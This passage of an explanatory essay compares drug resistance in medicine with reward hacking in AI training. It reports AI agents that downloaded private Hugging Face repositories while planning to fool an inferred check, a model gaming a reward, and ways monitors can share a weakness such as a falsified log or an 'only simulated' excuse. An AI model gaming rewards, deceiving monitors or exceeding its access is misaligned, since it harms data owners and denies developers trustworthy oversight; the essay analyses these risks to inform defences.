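Bacteria don't mutate in a useful direction in response to a second drug, so researchers can measure the mutation rate for each drug and multiply the rates to estimate the chance of resistance to both. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were preparing to fool a check whose existence they had only inferred. An agent like that can plan for two checks at once, so its chance of passing both may be far higher than the product of the separate chances.

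Planning also makes long exploits easier. If a microbe needs three mutations and the first two don't help it, selection won't favour microbes that have only those two. A model that plans can take two unrewarded steps because it predicts that the third will be rewarded. Refuges and drug combinations both work only if intermediate forms can't thrive, so their success is weak evidence that similar defences would stop a model that can plan ahead to the final step.

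The difference may be smaller early in training. Most of the early exploits in EleutherAI's study looked accidental, and a reward that reinforces accidents works much like selection acting on mutations. Calculations borrowed from medicine may therefore be more reliable for the first appearance of an exploit than for exploits found by a capable model that is already deliberately searching for them.

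Developers also have an advantage over doctors because they can undo a model's training, while doctors can't return tuberculosis bacteria to what they were in 1990. Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming a reward. A developer can repair the environment, restart from an earlier copy of the model, and repeat the same attack thousands of times to test the repair. Foreseeing the exact exploit therefore matters less, provided someone notices the cheating in time. Restarting doesn't help with harm outside the training run, such as agents downloading four private repositories from Hugging Face.

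In both medicine and AI, several defences can share one weakness. The mutations that Beckert and colleagues studied affect a pump that expels both bedaquiline and clofazimine from the tuberculosis bacterium. Both drugs were part of a standard treatment, so a single mutation could weaken two of the drugs some patients were taking. Similarly, two monitors checking an AI agent may both fail if they read the same falsified log, and two language models may both accept the excuse that an environment is only simulated.

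This kind of overlap is probably harder to measure for AI. Tuberculosis researchers can test two drugs on thousands of stored bacteria and see which mutations affect both. A developer can test two monitors on saved examples of cheating, but a later model may find a shared weakness that no earlier model could use. Two judges that read the same transcript seem more likely to fail together than checks that rest on different evidence, such as a network traffic log kept outside the sandbox and a review of the finished code.

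Medicine has also been able to learn from many failures, each of which left most patients alive. Influenza vaccines can fail badly one winter and be useful again a few years later, and GlaxoSmithKline stopped its trial after resistance appeared in three people. Developers can recover from most reward hacking at least as easily, since an inflated score usually hurts nobody, and they have already learned a good deal from it. The lesson from medicine would apply much less to an AI system whose first serious failure did irreversible harm on a large scale.

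Even the small failures may be harder to learn from in AI than in medicine. A patient with a resistant infection usually stays ill, which gives the doctor a reason to question the test. Clinicians in Eswatini could request sequencing when a patient wasn't improving. A successful exploit produces a high score, so the developer has to look for failures among the results that look best.
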